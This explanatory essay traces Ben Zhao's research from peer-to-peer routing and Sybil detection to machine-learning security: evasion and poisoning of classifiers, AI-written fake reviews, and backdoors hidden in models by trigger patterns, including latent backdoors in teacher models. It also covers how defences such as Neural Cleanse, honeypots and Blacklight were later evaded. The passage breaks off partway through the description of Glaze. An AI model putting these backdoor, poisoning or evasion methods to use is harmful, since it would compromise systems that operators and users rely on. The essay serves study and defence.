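# Ben Zhao's move from networks and security to machine learning security

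## Peer-to-peer networks and fake accounts, 1997 to 2013

Ben Y. Zhao is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who works on computer security, machine learning and networks. He received his first degree from Yale in 1997 and his doctorate from Berkeley in 2004. He taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara until 2017, then moved to Chicago, where he runs the SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) with Heather Zheng. A recent short biography from LightBox Expo describes him as an advocate for human artists against generative AI and the founder of ETCH, a nonprofit with a similar cause. His early work gives little sign of this interest. The publications listed in his curriculum vitae start with wireless networks, storage systems and ways for computers to find one another, and fake accounts on social networks become a regular subject only around 2010.

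On a University of Chicago profile page that lists awards up to 2024, Zhao explains this path by saying he has pursued problems "that I find intellectually interesting and meaningful". He lists peer-to-peer networks, then online social networks, radio spectrum, graph mining and user behaviour, and finally attacks on machine learning, where he has mostly worked since 2016. The phrase "meandering interests" appears in another University of Chicago profile of him, apparently an older one. Both pages are retrospective, so they are weak evidence of what he had in mind in 2004 or 2009. His papers from those years are better evidence, though the reasons given in their introductions are technical.

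### Tapestry

Around 2000, people who shared files over the internet had two main ways of finding them. Napster kept an index on central servers, while Gnutella passed each query from machine to machine, which limited how far the network could grow and could miss files that were there. Tapestry, the system Zhao built for his doctorate, was one of several attempts to find every file without a central index.

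Tapestry is an overlay network, a group of computers that route messages among themselves by their own rules on top of the internet. Zhao, Kubiatowicz and Joseph (2001) wrote in *Tapestry* that it was needed because data and services now moved around and existed in many copies, which strained older methods of looking things up by name. In his dissertation, *Decentralized Object Location and Routing*, Zhao (2004) targeted applications with potentially millions of users across the whole internet.

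Every machine in Tapestry, or node, has a random identifier. Real identifiers run to 40 hexadecimal digits (base 16, so a digit is anything from 0 to F), but four are enough to show the idea. Each node keeps a small table of other nodes, arranged by how many leading digits they share with its own identifier. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Tapestry*, the fuller account they published in 2004, use the example of a message that starts at node 5230 and has to reach node 42AD. It could travel like this:

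1. Node 5230 looks in its table for a node whose identifier starts with 4, and sends the message to 400F.
2. Node 400F looks for one that starts with 42, and picks 4227.
3. Node 4227 looks for one that starts with 42A, and picks 42A2.
4. Node 42A2 has 42AD in its table and delivers the message.

Each node along the way needs only the address of another node whose ID matches one more digit of the destination's ID, so no node needs a map of the whole network.

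This is also why the number of hops grows so slowly. With sixteen possible digits, each hop rules out about fifteen sixteenths of the remaining candidates. In a network of N nodes, roughly N/16 share the target's first digit, and N/16^k share the first k. The search ends when about one candidate remains, which happens when 16^k reaches N, or k = log₁₆ N, so making the network sixteen times larger adds one hop. A network of 65,536 nodes needs about four hops, and a network of a million needs about five.

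Files and other objects have identifiers from the same range as nodes. The node whose identifier best matches an object's is the object's "root". In one example, no node has the number of object 4378, so node 4377 serves as its root. A machine that holds an object sends a notice toward the root, and each node on the route keeps a pointer back to the machine. A request for the object travels toward the same root and often reaches a node with a pointer before it gets there.

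Zhao's Chicago biography calls Tapestry a distributed hash table, an overlay network that uses an item's numerical identifier to find the computer holding it, without a central index. That description is close enough for most purposes, but the 2004 paper distinguishes the two. A distributed hash table determines where copies of an item are stored, whereas Tapestry left that to the application, which could, for instance, place copies near the people who wanted them.

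The main application was OceanStore, a Berkeley project for long-lasting storage on a global scale, of which Zhao was a founding member. On a testbed of about 100 machines around the world, Zhao and colleagues found that messages to objects travelled at most about twice the shortest possible distance, and that nearly all requests succeeded even while many machines joined or failed at once. The testbed was far smaller than the networks of millions of machines envisioned in the dissertation. The tests also covered only accidental failures, not machines that deliberately sent false information, and the dissertation's closing chapter lists security under limitations and future work.

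### The Sybil attack

A Sybil is one of many false identities run by a single attacker, and a Sybil attack uses them to gain more influence in a system than one participant should have. Open networks are vulnerable because joining takes almost no effort. Ganesh, who co-wrote a first paper on the problem with Zhao in 2005, gave the cause on a slide as "nodeIDs are free". If a network lets anyone in and counts each identifier as a separate participant, it cannot easily detect that a thousand of them belong to one person.

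*Securing Structured Overlays against Identity Attacks* (2009), by Puttaswamy, Zheng and Zhao, examines what an attacker could do with such identities. It starts with a simpler attack that needs only one dishonest node. Suppose node 1023 sends a request for key 3222, whose rightful root is node 3223. A dishonest node on the route can intercept the request and reply that it is the root. Node 1023 cannot tell that the reply is false, because the small tables that let Tapestry grow show it only a small part of the network. The paper's example is a shopping cart at Amazon, which used a related design internally. A compromised server could return the cart with altered contents.

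The more hops a message takes, the more likely it is to reach a dishonest node. If a fraction p of the nodes is dishonest, a message that takes h hops reaches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^h. With a fifth of the nodes dishonest and four hops, the probability is 59%.

To strengthen the attack with Sybils, the attacker tries to fill the victim's routing table with these false identities, so that every outgoing message passes through a node he controls. The network assigns identifiers at random, so he has to keep collecting them until he gets ones that fit the table. A random identifier fits a particular slot at level l with probability 1/16^l, so the number he needs rises steeply with each level. Puttaswamy and colleagues calculated that filling the first two levels takes between 100 and 1,000 identifiers, filling four takes about 100,000, and filling five takes about a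 million. If identifiers are free, an attacker may be able to collect even a million without much difficulty.

In their defence, nodes regularly sign "existence proofs", which state that at least one live node exists in their part of the identifier range, and leave them with a few other nodes chosen by a fixed rule. A node that gets a suspicious reply asks for the proofs. If one shows that a node closer to the key was alive at the time, the reply was false. In a deployed test network with 20% dishonest nodes, the defence detected about 95% or more of attacks, and about 90% when the dishonest nodes also threw away any proofs that passed through them. Detection fell considerably when nodes came and went every few minutes.

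The design also assumed a central authority that issues identifiers and certificates. According to the paper, the detection would work without one, but the authority is what limits the supply of Sybils, and it brings back a gatekeeper in a kind of system that people built to avoid one. The paper also mentions a defence based on social networks, which other researchers had proposed. They reasoned that an attacker can make identities for free but cannot so easily make real people befriend them.

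### From overlays to social networks

That proposal gives a plausible link between Zhao's two subjects, although he does not explain why he changed direction in the introductions to the papers on either side of the move. The two subjects overlap in his publication list. He co-wrote a paper on a "peer-to-peer social network" in 2004, and one on users who colluded in Maze, a Chinese file-sharing system, in 2007. The identity-attack paper came out in October 2009, six months after his group presented *User Interactions in Social Networks and their Implications* at the EuroSys conference. He continued to publish papers on peer-to-peer storage into 2010.

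In the EuroSys paper, Christo Wilson, Zhao and three others asked whether friend links on a social network reflect real interaction between people. The social defences relied on these links as evidence of trust, which would be poor evidence if users accepted strangers as friends and never spoke to them. The group continued this work with a study of "latent" interactions in 2010 and a longer journal version of the EuroSys paper in 2012.

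Research of this kind needs large amounts of data from running networks. Researchers without a company's cooperation usually get it by crawling, in which a program visits and copies one page after another. In June 2010, Wilson, Zhao and three colleagues presented SpikeStrip, a tool to limit the crawling of social network data. Eighteen months later, members of the group were themselves crawling Facebook to study fake profiles. Zhao returned to the subject of crawling in the 2020s, when crawlers were collecting data for AI companies.

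### Sybils on Renren

The clearest test of the social defences came from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users and a design much like Facebook's. Renren wanted to protect its users better, so it gave Zhao's group and its partners at Peking University access to user data and server logs, and let them run prototypes on the live site. The researchers wanted to know whether Sybils behaved as the existing theory required, which nobody had checked on a large network of this kind.

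Yang, Wilson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), began with 1,000 known Sybils and 1,000 normal accounts, which volunteers checked by hand. They counted as Sybils only accounts made for spam or attacks on privacy, and left out second accounts that people open for harmless reasons. Sybils sent friend requests much faster than normal users, and other people accepted 26% of those requests on average, against 79% for normal users. A Sybil's friends were also hardly ever friends with each other. The clustering coefficient, which measures how common such friendships are, averaged 0.0006 for Sybils and 0.0386 for normal users.

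A simple rule could exploit this by flagging any account that sent more than 20 requests in the chosen period, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had a clustering coefficient below 0.01. The rule caught 98.7% of the Sybils in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal accounts, about as good as a machine-learning classifier that needed more computation. Renren deployed a version with self-adjusting thresholds in August 2010 and used it to ban about 100,000 accounts by the following February. During two weeks in December, the company received about 1.5 complaints for every 100 bans, and nearly half of those came from accounts that turned out to be Sybils.

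The more important result was about how Sybils connect. SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, the best-known social defences of the time, all assumed that an attacker can link his fake accounts to each other freely, but that real people will mostly refuse to link to them. The fakes should therefore form a dense cluster with only a few links to everyone else, and an algorithm can find the cluster by looking for those few links. These systems had worked on real social graphs to which researchers had added artificial clusters of Sybils.

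Renren's Sybils were linked mostly to normal users rather than to each other. The researchers added about 560,000 Sybils that the company had caught by other means, and examined the friendships of all 660,000 or so. Only 20% had a Sybil friend. (The paper's introduction gives the share with none as "over 70%", while the analysis and conclusion give 80%.) Most of that 20% belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts. The group had 134,941 links among its own members and 9.8 million links to normal users, a ratio of about 1 to 73. Every connected group of Sybils had more links to normal users than among its own members, the reverse of the pattern the algorithms rely on.

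The links between Sybils seem to have been mostly accidental. They appeared at random points in each account's history, whereas an attacker who wanted his accounts to look established would have linked them to each other before approaching real users. Yang and colleagues examined three commercial programs for managing fake accounts and found that they target popular users. Successful Sybils are popular too, and Sybils accept nearly every friend request, so one fake account sometimes befriends another without its owner knowing.

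The new detector looked for accounts whose friends did not know each other, so it would tend to miss Sybils in tight clusters. The 100,000 accounts it found are therefore not independent evidence that clusters are rare. The other 560,000 mostly are, since Renren had found them through spam filters, keyword searches and user reports. A bigger limit is that all of these accounts come from one network. Researchers did find communities of Sybils on Tuenti, a Spanish network, where a detector of the kind that failed on Renren worked well. The Renren finding disproves the general claim that Sybils must cluster, though they may sometimes do so.

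*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, the longer version by Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), says that Sybils elsewhere may behave differently. It also reports that Sybils with no friendship links between them were promoting the same spam blogs at the same times, which pointed to a common owner. Because the details of the detector were now public, Yang, Wilson and colleagues considered what an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes tactics to beat it, would do. Against Sybils that work together to get past the friend-request rule, they proposed combining the rule with the older search for communities.

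### Human judges and click records

In 2013 the group presented two alternatives to using friend links to detect Sybils. The first was human judgment. Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) argued in *Social Turing Tests* that attackers could copy profile details and collect real friends but would still struggle to fool an attentive person. They had another reason to look beyond automatic filters. The group had recently studied crowdturfing, the practice of paying crowds of real people to post fake reviews, comments or endorsements, and some of those workers were also making fake accounts by hand.

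They showed people real and fake profiles from Renren and Facebook, with photos and messages, and asked which were fake. The judges were computer science professors and students ("experts"), workers hired online for about one cent per profile, and communications undergraduates. Each group's verdict on a profile was its majority vote.

| Profiles | Judges | Fakes missed | Real profiles called fake |
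|---|---|---|---|
| Renren | Chinese experts | 3% | 0% |
| Renren | Chinese paid workers | 63% | 0% |
| Facebook, US | US experts | 9.4% | 0% |
| Facebook, US | US paid workers | 18.7% | 2% |
| Facebook, US | US undergraduates | 6.25% | 2% |
| Facebook, India | Indian experts | 16% | 0% |
| Facebook, India | Indian paid workers | 50% | 0% |

Nobody mistook many real users for fakes, which matters a lot to a company that might ban them. But the low-paid workers missed many fakes, and adding more of them did not help. When the researchers kept only workers who had judged at least 70% of profiles correctly, the share of missed fakes fell to 10% or less in all three countries.

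From this, Wang and colleagues designed a layered system. Automatic filters and user reports first pick out suspicious profiles. Ordinary workers vote on those, and the most accurate workers vote again on the disputed ones. In simulations with the Chinese workers, the weakest group, the best version missed 0.7% of fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real users, with about six votes per profile. For a network like Tuenti, with 12,000 user reports a day, they estimated the system would cost $400 a day, compared with roughly $2,240 for the moderators Tuenti employed.

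The 0.7% is probably too optimistic. The simulation gave each worker a fixed chance of being right on every profile, so mistakes cancelled out as votes came in. In the experiment, some profiles fooled most of the workers, which is how a majority vote could miss 63% of the fakes on Renren. Removing poor workers reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. The authors left open what to do about attackers who sign up as judges to learn what gives a fake away.

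The second detector, described by Wang, Konolige and colleagues (2013) in *You are How You Click*, used clickstreams, the sequences of actions that accounts take on a site, such as opening a profile, sending a request or looking at a photo. The researchers were motivated by the fake product reviews, spam, malware and sham political campaigns that Sybils made possible, and by the failure of existing tools to stop them. Fake accounts are run for a purpose, which affects the order and pace of their clicks. The method groups accounts with similar clickstreams, then uses a small number of known accounts to tell which groups are malicious. It thus reused the clustering idea, with similar behaviour in place of friendship. An attacker can easily avoid befriending his own accounts, but if he makes them browse like ordinary people they have less time for spam.

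Wang and colleagues tested the prototype with Renren and LinkedIn on the companies' own data, and both companies were interested in going further. Two years later, in a Santa Barbara press release, *You are what you click* (2015), Zhao called the accuracy "exceptional" and said the method had caught attacks nobody had predicted, "simply by noting how large groups of users act similarly to each other". He was assessing his own method, and he gave no error rate. The method also needs records that only the company running the site has, so ordinary users could not run it themselves.

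## Machine learning becomes the target, 2012 to 2022

Most defences against fake accounts at the time looked for software. Websites asked visitors to read distorted letters (a CAPTCHA) or blocked accounts that acted faster than a person could. The paid workers who made fake accounts by hand, and earned a few cents for a fake post, passed these tests easily because they were people. Zhao's group first measured the market for this work and then built classifiers to catch the workers. Testing how those classifiers could fail led the group towards attacks on machine learning itself.

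### The crowdturfing market

Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Serf and Turf*, called the trade "crowdturfing", from crowdsourcing and "astroturfing", which means staging a campaign to look like a spontaneous popular movement. In September 2011 they crawled the two largest Chinese sites for it, Zhubajie and Sandaha, whose records of past jobs were public. A customer posts a campaign, for example a hundred forum posts that praise a shop. Workers write the posts and send back links or screenshots as proof. The customer accepts or rejects each submission, and the site keeps 20% of the money.

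Zhubajie had hosted about 76,000 of these campaigns since 2006, with 169,000 workers. Sandaha, which opened in 2010, had hosted about 3,000. The paper's text lists total spending of more than $4 million, but the figures in its table add up to about $3.2 million. Either way, the market was small but growing exponentially. Most accepted submissions paid about 11 cents. Nearly 70% of workers had earned less than a dollar in total, while the top 5% had earned 80% of the money.

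The researchers also bought campaigns themselves to test whether the advertising worked. They ran nine, at $15 each, for an iPhone dealer, a holiday in the Maldives and a car company's raffle, and routed the links through their own server to count clicks. The 224 workers who responded made 894 submissions, and six campaigns filled up within a few hours. Messages in QQ chat groups drew more clicks than posts on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, although the messages reached only a fifth as many people. Wang and colleagues called the campaigns benign because the businesses were real, but the adverts were still unsolicited.

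### Attacking their own detectors

In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise these workers on Weibo, then tried to defeat the classifiers. They thought earlier theoretical research had used unrealistic threat models (assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do), in which the attacker knew either everything about the classifier or nothing.

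Using the crowdturfing sites' own records of 20,416 campaigns, the researchers identified 28,947 Weibo accounts that had done at least one paid task and were still active, and compared them with 371,588 ordinary accounts. The workers' profiles looked normal. More than three quarters of the accounts were over a year old, and most had at least as many followers as accounts they followed. But they posted in bursts, rarely used phones and received few comments. The best classifier, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), used 35 such features and was right about 95% of the time. It was right 99% of the time for "professionals", the 8.9% of workers who had done more than 100 tasks and who did about 90% of the work.

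The researchers then simulated two kinds of attack. In evasion, a worker changes some of his features to match those of a typical user. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data so that the model trained on it gives wrong results. The sites' administrators could do this because the defenders took their list of known workers from the sites' public records. If an administrator added innocent Weibo accounts to the list, the classifier would learn to treat some normal behaviour as suspicious.

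| Attack | What the attacker knows or controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker changes the five features that help him most | Everything about the classifier | 99% of workers escape all four classifiers |
| All workers change the same 15 features | Everything about the classifier | 99% escape all four classifiers |
| Each worker changes the 15 features on which he differs most from normal users | Only how normal users behave | Up to 98% escape the weakest classifier |
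| Site adds random innocent accounts to its records | Part of the training data | False positives rise by over 10 points for random forests, under 5 for the most resistant classifier |
| Site adds innocent accounts with a chosen trait | Part of the training data | Errors can rise by over 20 points |
| Site makes its workers behave more normally | Workers' behaviour | Errors rise by 4 points at most |

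Wang and colleagues concluded that realistic evasion is much less effective than evasion with full knowledge. It is less effective in that workers have to change many more features, but a worker who changes enough of them can still escape. As with the clickstream detector, the main protection is the effort it takes to imitate an ordinary user.

They also found that the more closely a classifier fitted a narrow group, the easier it was to fool. The classifier for professionals was the most accurate and lost the most under attack. They named random forests as an exception that stayed accurate and robust, but random forests did worse than a simpler method in the poisoning tests. All of these attacks were simulations that treated the features as independent, and no real workers tried to evade the detectors.

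### Restaurant reviews from a neural network

In the next paper, *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use a neural network to replace the people who write fake reviews. Human-written reviews cost $1 to $10 each by an earlier estimate, and nearly $20 on average in a sample of forum adverts. Human writers also tend to post in bursts, which makes a campaign easier to notice.

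Their network read text one character at a time and learned to predict the next one. To write a review, it gave every possible character a score o, and the program picked one at random with probability proportional to e^(o/T), where T is the "temperature", then added it to the text and repeated. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely character, and the reviews become repetitive ("the food is always great" appears twice in one short example). A higher temperature gives more variety and more mistakes. Training on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews took about three days on one graphics card. A second program then replaced food words with ones from reviews of the target restaurant, so that a review in the style of a Japanese restaurant could be used for an Italian one.

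The researchers tested the generated reviews on people by giving 600 surveys to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each survey showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them generated by the network, and asked which were fake. At the temperature that worked best for the attacker, the workers caught only 16.2% of the generated reviews, and only 40.6% of the reviews they flagged were generated. In a second round, workers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real. The generated ones scored 3.15 out of 5 and the real ones 3.28.

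Zhao later said in an interview that users "couldn't tell the difference" and had marked as many of the fake reviews as of the real ones. This slightly overstates the result, because workers missed most of the fakes but still did better than guessing. About one review in eight was generated, so the published figures imply that workers flagged roughly 16% of the generated reviews and 3% of the real ones.

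A network of fixed size cannot store everything about the text it learned from, so the characters it produces follow slightly different patterns from those in human writing. The proposed defence used these differences to detect generated reviews. Yao and colleagues trained one network on known generated reviews and another on real ones, then checked which better predicted each new review, character by character. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.98 with 120,000 known generated reviews for training and 0.80 with 1,000.

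An attacker could respond with a larger network, but Yao and colleagues argued that this would take too much computation. Doubling the size of the largest network in their attack reduced detection by only 2.7% and increased training time by 435%. This argument no longer holds, because an attacker can now use a large language model that a company has already trained. Other researchers had already simplified the method in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), which started from a whole genuine review and needed no separate step to replace words. The result about human readers has held up much better than the detector.

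### Why Zhao turned to neural networks

Zhao gave his reasons in early 2019 on Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast. He said he had "resisted the sort of lure of deep learning" for quite a while because the field was crowded and overhyped. He then decided he could help counter the hype, and "pop a couple of balloons", by looking at problems other people were ignoring. He also credited what some people had called his "adversarial curiosity".

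Zhao also had a more serious worry, that companies or government agencies might deploy machine learning tools without understanding the consequences. He thought the tools were powerful but "not sufficiently well studied or vetted". He had once been fascinated by the idea of machines taking over, but had come to think that things would "probably get worse before it gets to that point". *The (In)security of Today's Machine Learning Systems* (2018), the University of Chicago's announcement of his Harper Lecture in October 2018, similarly described companies "rushing to adopt and deploy" machine learning, with prototypes for facial recognition in buildings and traffic sign recognition in self-driving cars, and asked whether the technology was ready. Zhao gave these reasons while the work was under way, so they are better evidence of his motives than the later profile pages.

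*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) also included facial recognition and traffic signs among its test cases. Companies rarely have enough data to train a large image classifier from scratch, so they usually take a public "teacher" model, keep most of its layers fixed and retrain the rest on their own images to produce a "student" model. The paper showed how an attacker could use the public teacher to fool a private student.

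Suppose the attacker wants the student to mistake a photo of one person, x, for a photo of another, x_t. He looks for an altered photo x′ that solves

minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)), subject to d(x′, x) < P

T_K is the teacher's output at layer K, the last fixed layer, and D is the distance between two such outputs. The limit P keeps the visible change d too small to notice. A small change chosen to make a model misclassify its input is called an adversarial perturbation. The student's later layers receive only the output of layer K, so if the outputs for both photos match, the student gives them the same label, however those later layers were trained.

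The attack succeeded in 92.6% of attempts on a face recognition model with only its last layer retrained, but in only 1.1% of attempts on a flower classifier with every layer retrained. Wang and colleagues compared the shared teachers to the "supernodes" of overlay networks, busy machines whose failure affects many others. The group had returned to a weakness of centralised systems, which Zhao had tried to replace in his first papers.

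### Neural Cleanse

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. On the podcast, Zhao gave the example of a sticker that makes a self-driving car read any road sign as a no-parking sign. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding a small white square to some of the training images and changing their labels to the one he wants. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the square. It works normally on everything else, so ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor.

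In 2019 *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presented a way to find such backdoors. The defender has the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but does not know whether there is a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which label it produces. The method relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. Making a clean face recognition model identify everyone as Bill Gates takes a large change to their photos, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has trained in a backdoor for that label.

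The method therefore looks for the smallest patch that forces each label in turn. A patch has a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying it to an image x gives

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a candidate label y_t, the program then solves

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|, for x in X

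where f is the model and X is the set of clean images. The first term, ℓ, is large when the model does not give the patched images the label y_t. The second term is the total size of the mask, so it penalises large patches. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and the program adjusts it so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one patch size for each label, and the remaining question is whether any of them is abnormally small. The program finds the median size and measures how far each size is from it. The median of those distances is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

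anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if patch sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags any label with an index above 2 and a patch smaller than the median. If the median size were 60 pixels and the median absolute deviation were 10, a label that needed 15 pixels would have an index of about 3. Medians suit this purpose because a few extreme values hardly affect them.

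Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models. Four were their own, for recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, and two came from the inventors of a different backdoor attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean version of every model scored below 2. In four of the infected models, the program flagged only the infected label. It also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a model with 1,283 faces, and one in another model. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem, because the extra labels were unusually easy to attack even without a backdoor. The infected label had the smallest patch in every model, so a user would know which one to suspect first.

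In the four models that the group had infected, the patches appeared in the same corner as the attacker's square and looked roughly like it. In the other two, they appeared somewhere else and were about a tenth and a sixth of the original trigger's size, yet they set off the same backdoor. The method finds a trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. A defender can use the recovered trigger to filter out suspicious inputs or to repair the model, by removing the neurons that respond to it or by retraining the model to ignore it.

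The search can be slow. Searching the model with 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely labels early, and a full search of the largest models could take up to 17 days. A more basic limit is the assumption that a trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels. In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues from a different group pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods miss triggers that work in other ways, such as by changing the style of the whole image.

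Zhao's own group found another gap within months. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes "latent" backdoors, which an attacker hides in a teacher model to target a label that the teacher does not yet have. The backdoor becomes active only when someone trains a student model that includes the label. Neural Cleanse checks a model label by label, so it cannot detect the backdoor in the teacher. Only one of the four defences that the researchers tried worked, and it could make the model less accurate.

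The group's later defences met similar problems. Its "honeypot" method of 2020 planted weaknesses in a model so that an attacker searching for a perturbation would find one of them and be detected. Blacklight (2022) looked for the long series of nearly identical queries that an attacker sends when he can see only a model's answers. Other researchers later defeated the honeypots with attacks designed to avoid the planted weaknesses, and Blacklight with attacks designed to make the queries less alike. Poison Forensics (2022) had the more modest aim of tracing a successful attack back to the poisoned training data responsible. Zhao had expected something like this. He said on the podcast that none of the solutions were permanent, though he was talking about fake text and video.

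### Did the shift happen in 2016?

Zhao has said that he has worked mostly on attacks on machine learning since 2016. This can be checked against an April 2024 copy of his curriculum vitae. The count below covers conference and workshop papers, grouped by the year of the event, but not journal articles. A paper counts as machine learning security if its title shows that it is about attacks on machine learning models, defences for them or their robustness.

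| Year | Papers | On machine learning security |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | 0 |
| 2017 | 10 | 0 |
| 2018 | 7 | 1 |
| 2019 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 |

By this rule, five of the 42 papers from 2016 to 2021 count. The rule leaves out work in which a model is the threat: the 2017 work on generated reviews, the 2020 Fawkes tool against facial recognition, and a 2021 study of synthetic voices. Including those three raises the count to eight, and 2022 is still the first year in which most of the listed papers are on the subject.

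Zhao's date of 2016 is plausible as a beginning. Papers usually appear a year or so after the work begins, so the research on generated reviews, which the group presented in October 2017, may well have started then. *Man vs. Machine* had tested both evasion and poisoning two years before the date he gives, though on simpler classifiers than neural networks. But "mostly" describes the published work only from 2022. Even the page announcing the 2018 lecture on insecure machine learning included a biography that listed Zhao's current projects as user behaviour, the security of online and mobile communities, and wireless systems.

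## Attacks used to protect people, 2020 to 2025

In 2018 and 2019, Zhao mostly worried that untested machine learning might fail. But face recognition and image generators could harm people even when they worked well. From 2020, his group turned techniques it had studied as attacks, such as small perturbations and poisoned images, into tools people could use to protect their photos or paintings from companies that had copied them without asking to train models.

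### From microphones to faces

One of the first protective tools was a bracelet that disables nearby microphones. Zhao had wanted a smart speaker for the office he shared with Heather Zheng, but she refused because it would always be listening. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), they ruled out unplugging it because it had a battery, and a cover would not have worked either. SAND Lab and another Chicago group, the Human Computer Integration Lab, built the bracelet instead and presented it at the CHI conference in 2020.

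*Fawkes*, released the same year, did something similar for photos. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) developed it in response to Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos and trained a model to recognise the people in them without their knowledge. They wrote that "private citizens need tools to protect themselves" from such models, and mentioned the jammer as an earlier device that could "restore personal agency".

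A face recognition model turns each photo into a list of numbers, called its features, and is trained to give similar features to photos of the same person. Fawkes selects a stranger whose features are very unlike the user's, then changes the user's photo slightly until its features resemble the stranger's. The group's 2018 attack on student models used almost the same calculation, but on photos given to a finished model. A Fawkes user alters the photos that a company will train on, so the model learns the wrong features for the user's name. When a street camera later captures the user's real face, its features don't match the ones learned for that name, and the model identifies the user as someone else.

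Fawkes gave 100% protection when the user and the company had the same feature extractor. It worked less well when the extractors differed, so Shan and colleagues computed the changes on an extractor trained to resist small perturbations, which raised protection to 95% or more. They also uploaded 50 altered photos of one co-author to services run by Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, a Chinese company. None of the three recognised that person in 32 unaltered photos. Without that training, Fawkes had protected only 34% of the photos on Amazon and none on Face++.

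The main weakness was that friends, employers and newspapers may post unaltered photos of the user. Protection fell below 39% once these made up more than 15% of the company's photos of the user. The proposed remedy drew on the group's older subject, networks and security. The user opens a fake account, called a Sybil, and fills it with pictures of someone else, altered so that their features match those of the user's real face. The model then links similar features to two names and often returns the wrong one. With one Sybil, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the photos of the user were unaltered.

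*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested the released versions of Fawkes and reported much worse results. The original version substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one it was designed to fool. Version 1.0, from April 2021, always fooled its own target and worked on several other models, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. A company with access to the tool could also train a model that recognised Fawkes users as well as it recognised anyone else, or detect altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

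Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' main objection was that a user has to commit to an alteration before posting a photo and cannot change it once someone has copied the file, while the company can wait for a better model and run it on the old photos. This objection would apply to any tool of this kind. Early users could not fix the problem by updating, because a user with half their photos altered by each version was misidentified only 6% of the time. The researchers concluded that only legislation would help. They also warned that the tool could do harm, since people who trusted it might post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

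Shan and colleagues had conceded part of this in advance. They wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, and hoped later work would find longer-lasting protection.

### The artists' approach

Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect the photos of herself on her website. In 2022 she emailed the lab to ask if it would work on her art. It would not. Zhao later told an audience at a Chicago anime convention that the researchers were "utterly confused" by the request and wondered, "Why does art need protection?" University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* describes the talk.

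He got an answer that November at an online town hall held by the Concept Art Association, a group for artists who design characters and settings for films and games. Greg Rutkowski, who has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons, described searching for his own name and finding AI imitations of his work. Zhao was first in line when the hosts took questions. He suggested a tool that would turn art into digital junk when someone scraped it, or one that tracked how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Karla Ortiz, the artist who hosted the meeting, said she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone typed her name into a prompt. Zheng, who was listening, remembers being shocked.

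Zhao and Zheng tell the story a little differently. In Zhao's version, as the university's magazine reports it, the email came from Van Deun, and he wrote back to her in the autumn once he realised that she had meant generative AI. Zheng remembered emails from "some artists" on a mailing list, who then invited the lab to the town hall, when she spoke on the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast in 2024. Chicago magazine dates Van Deun's email to no later than June 2022, while Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Glaze* that artists reached out in September. There may have been several emails. In every version, artists contacted the lab first, and the lab needed some persuading that there was a problem.

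The lab then surveyed 1,156 artists. 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. More than 95% posted their work online, and about half of those had removed some of it or expected to. Shan and colleagues were surprised that many artists objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. The survey went out through artists' professional networks, with help from artists already campaigning on the issue, so respondents were probably more worried than artists in general.

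### Glaze

Glaze defends against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on one artist's works so that it imitates that artist. The fine-tuning can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Fawkes failed on art because of what the features contain. A face recognition model mainly needs to know who someone is, so its features are mostly about identity. An image generator has to be able to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also cover objects, positions and colours. Fawkes changes all of these at once and uses up the small amount of visible change available on things that have nothing to do with style. Nobody knows how to pick out the style features directly, so Glaze finds them by comparison:

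1. It picks a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Cubism for a realist painter.
2. It uses an existing image generator to make a copy of the artwork in that style, with the same subject and layout.
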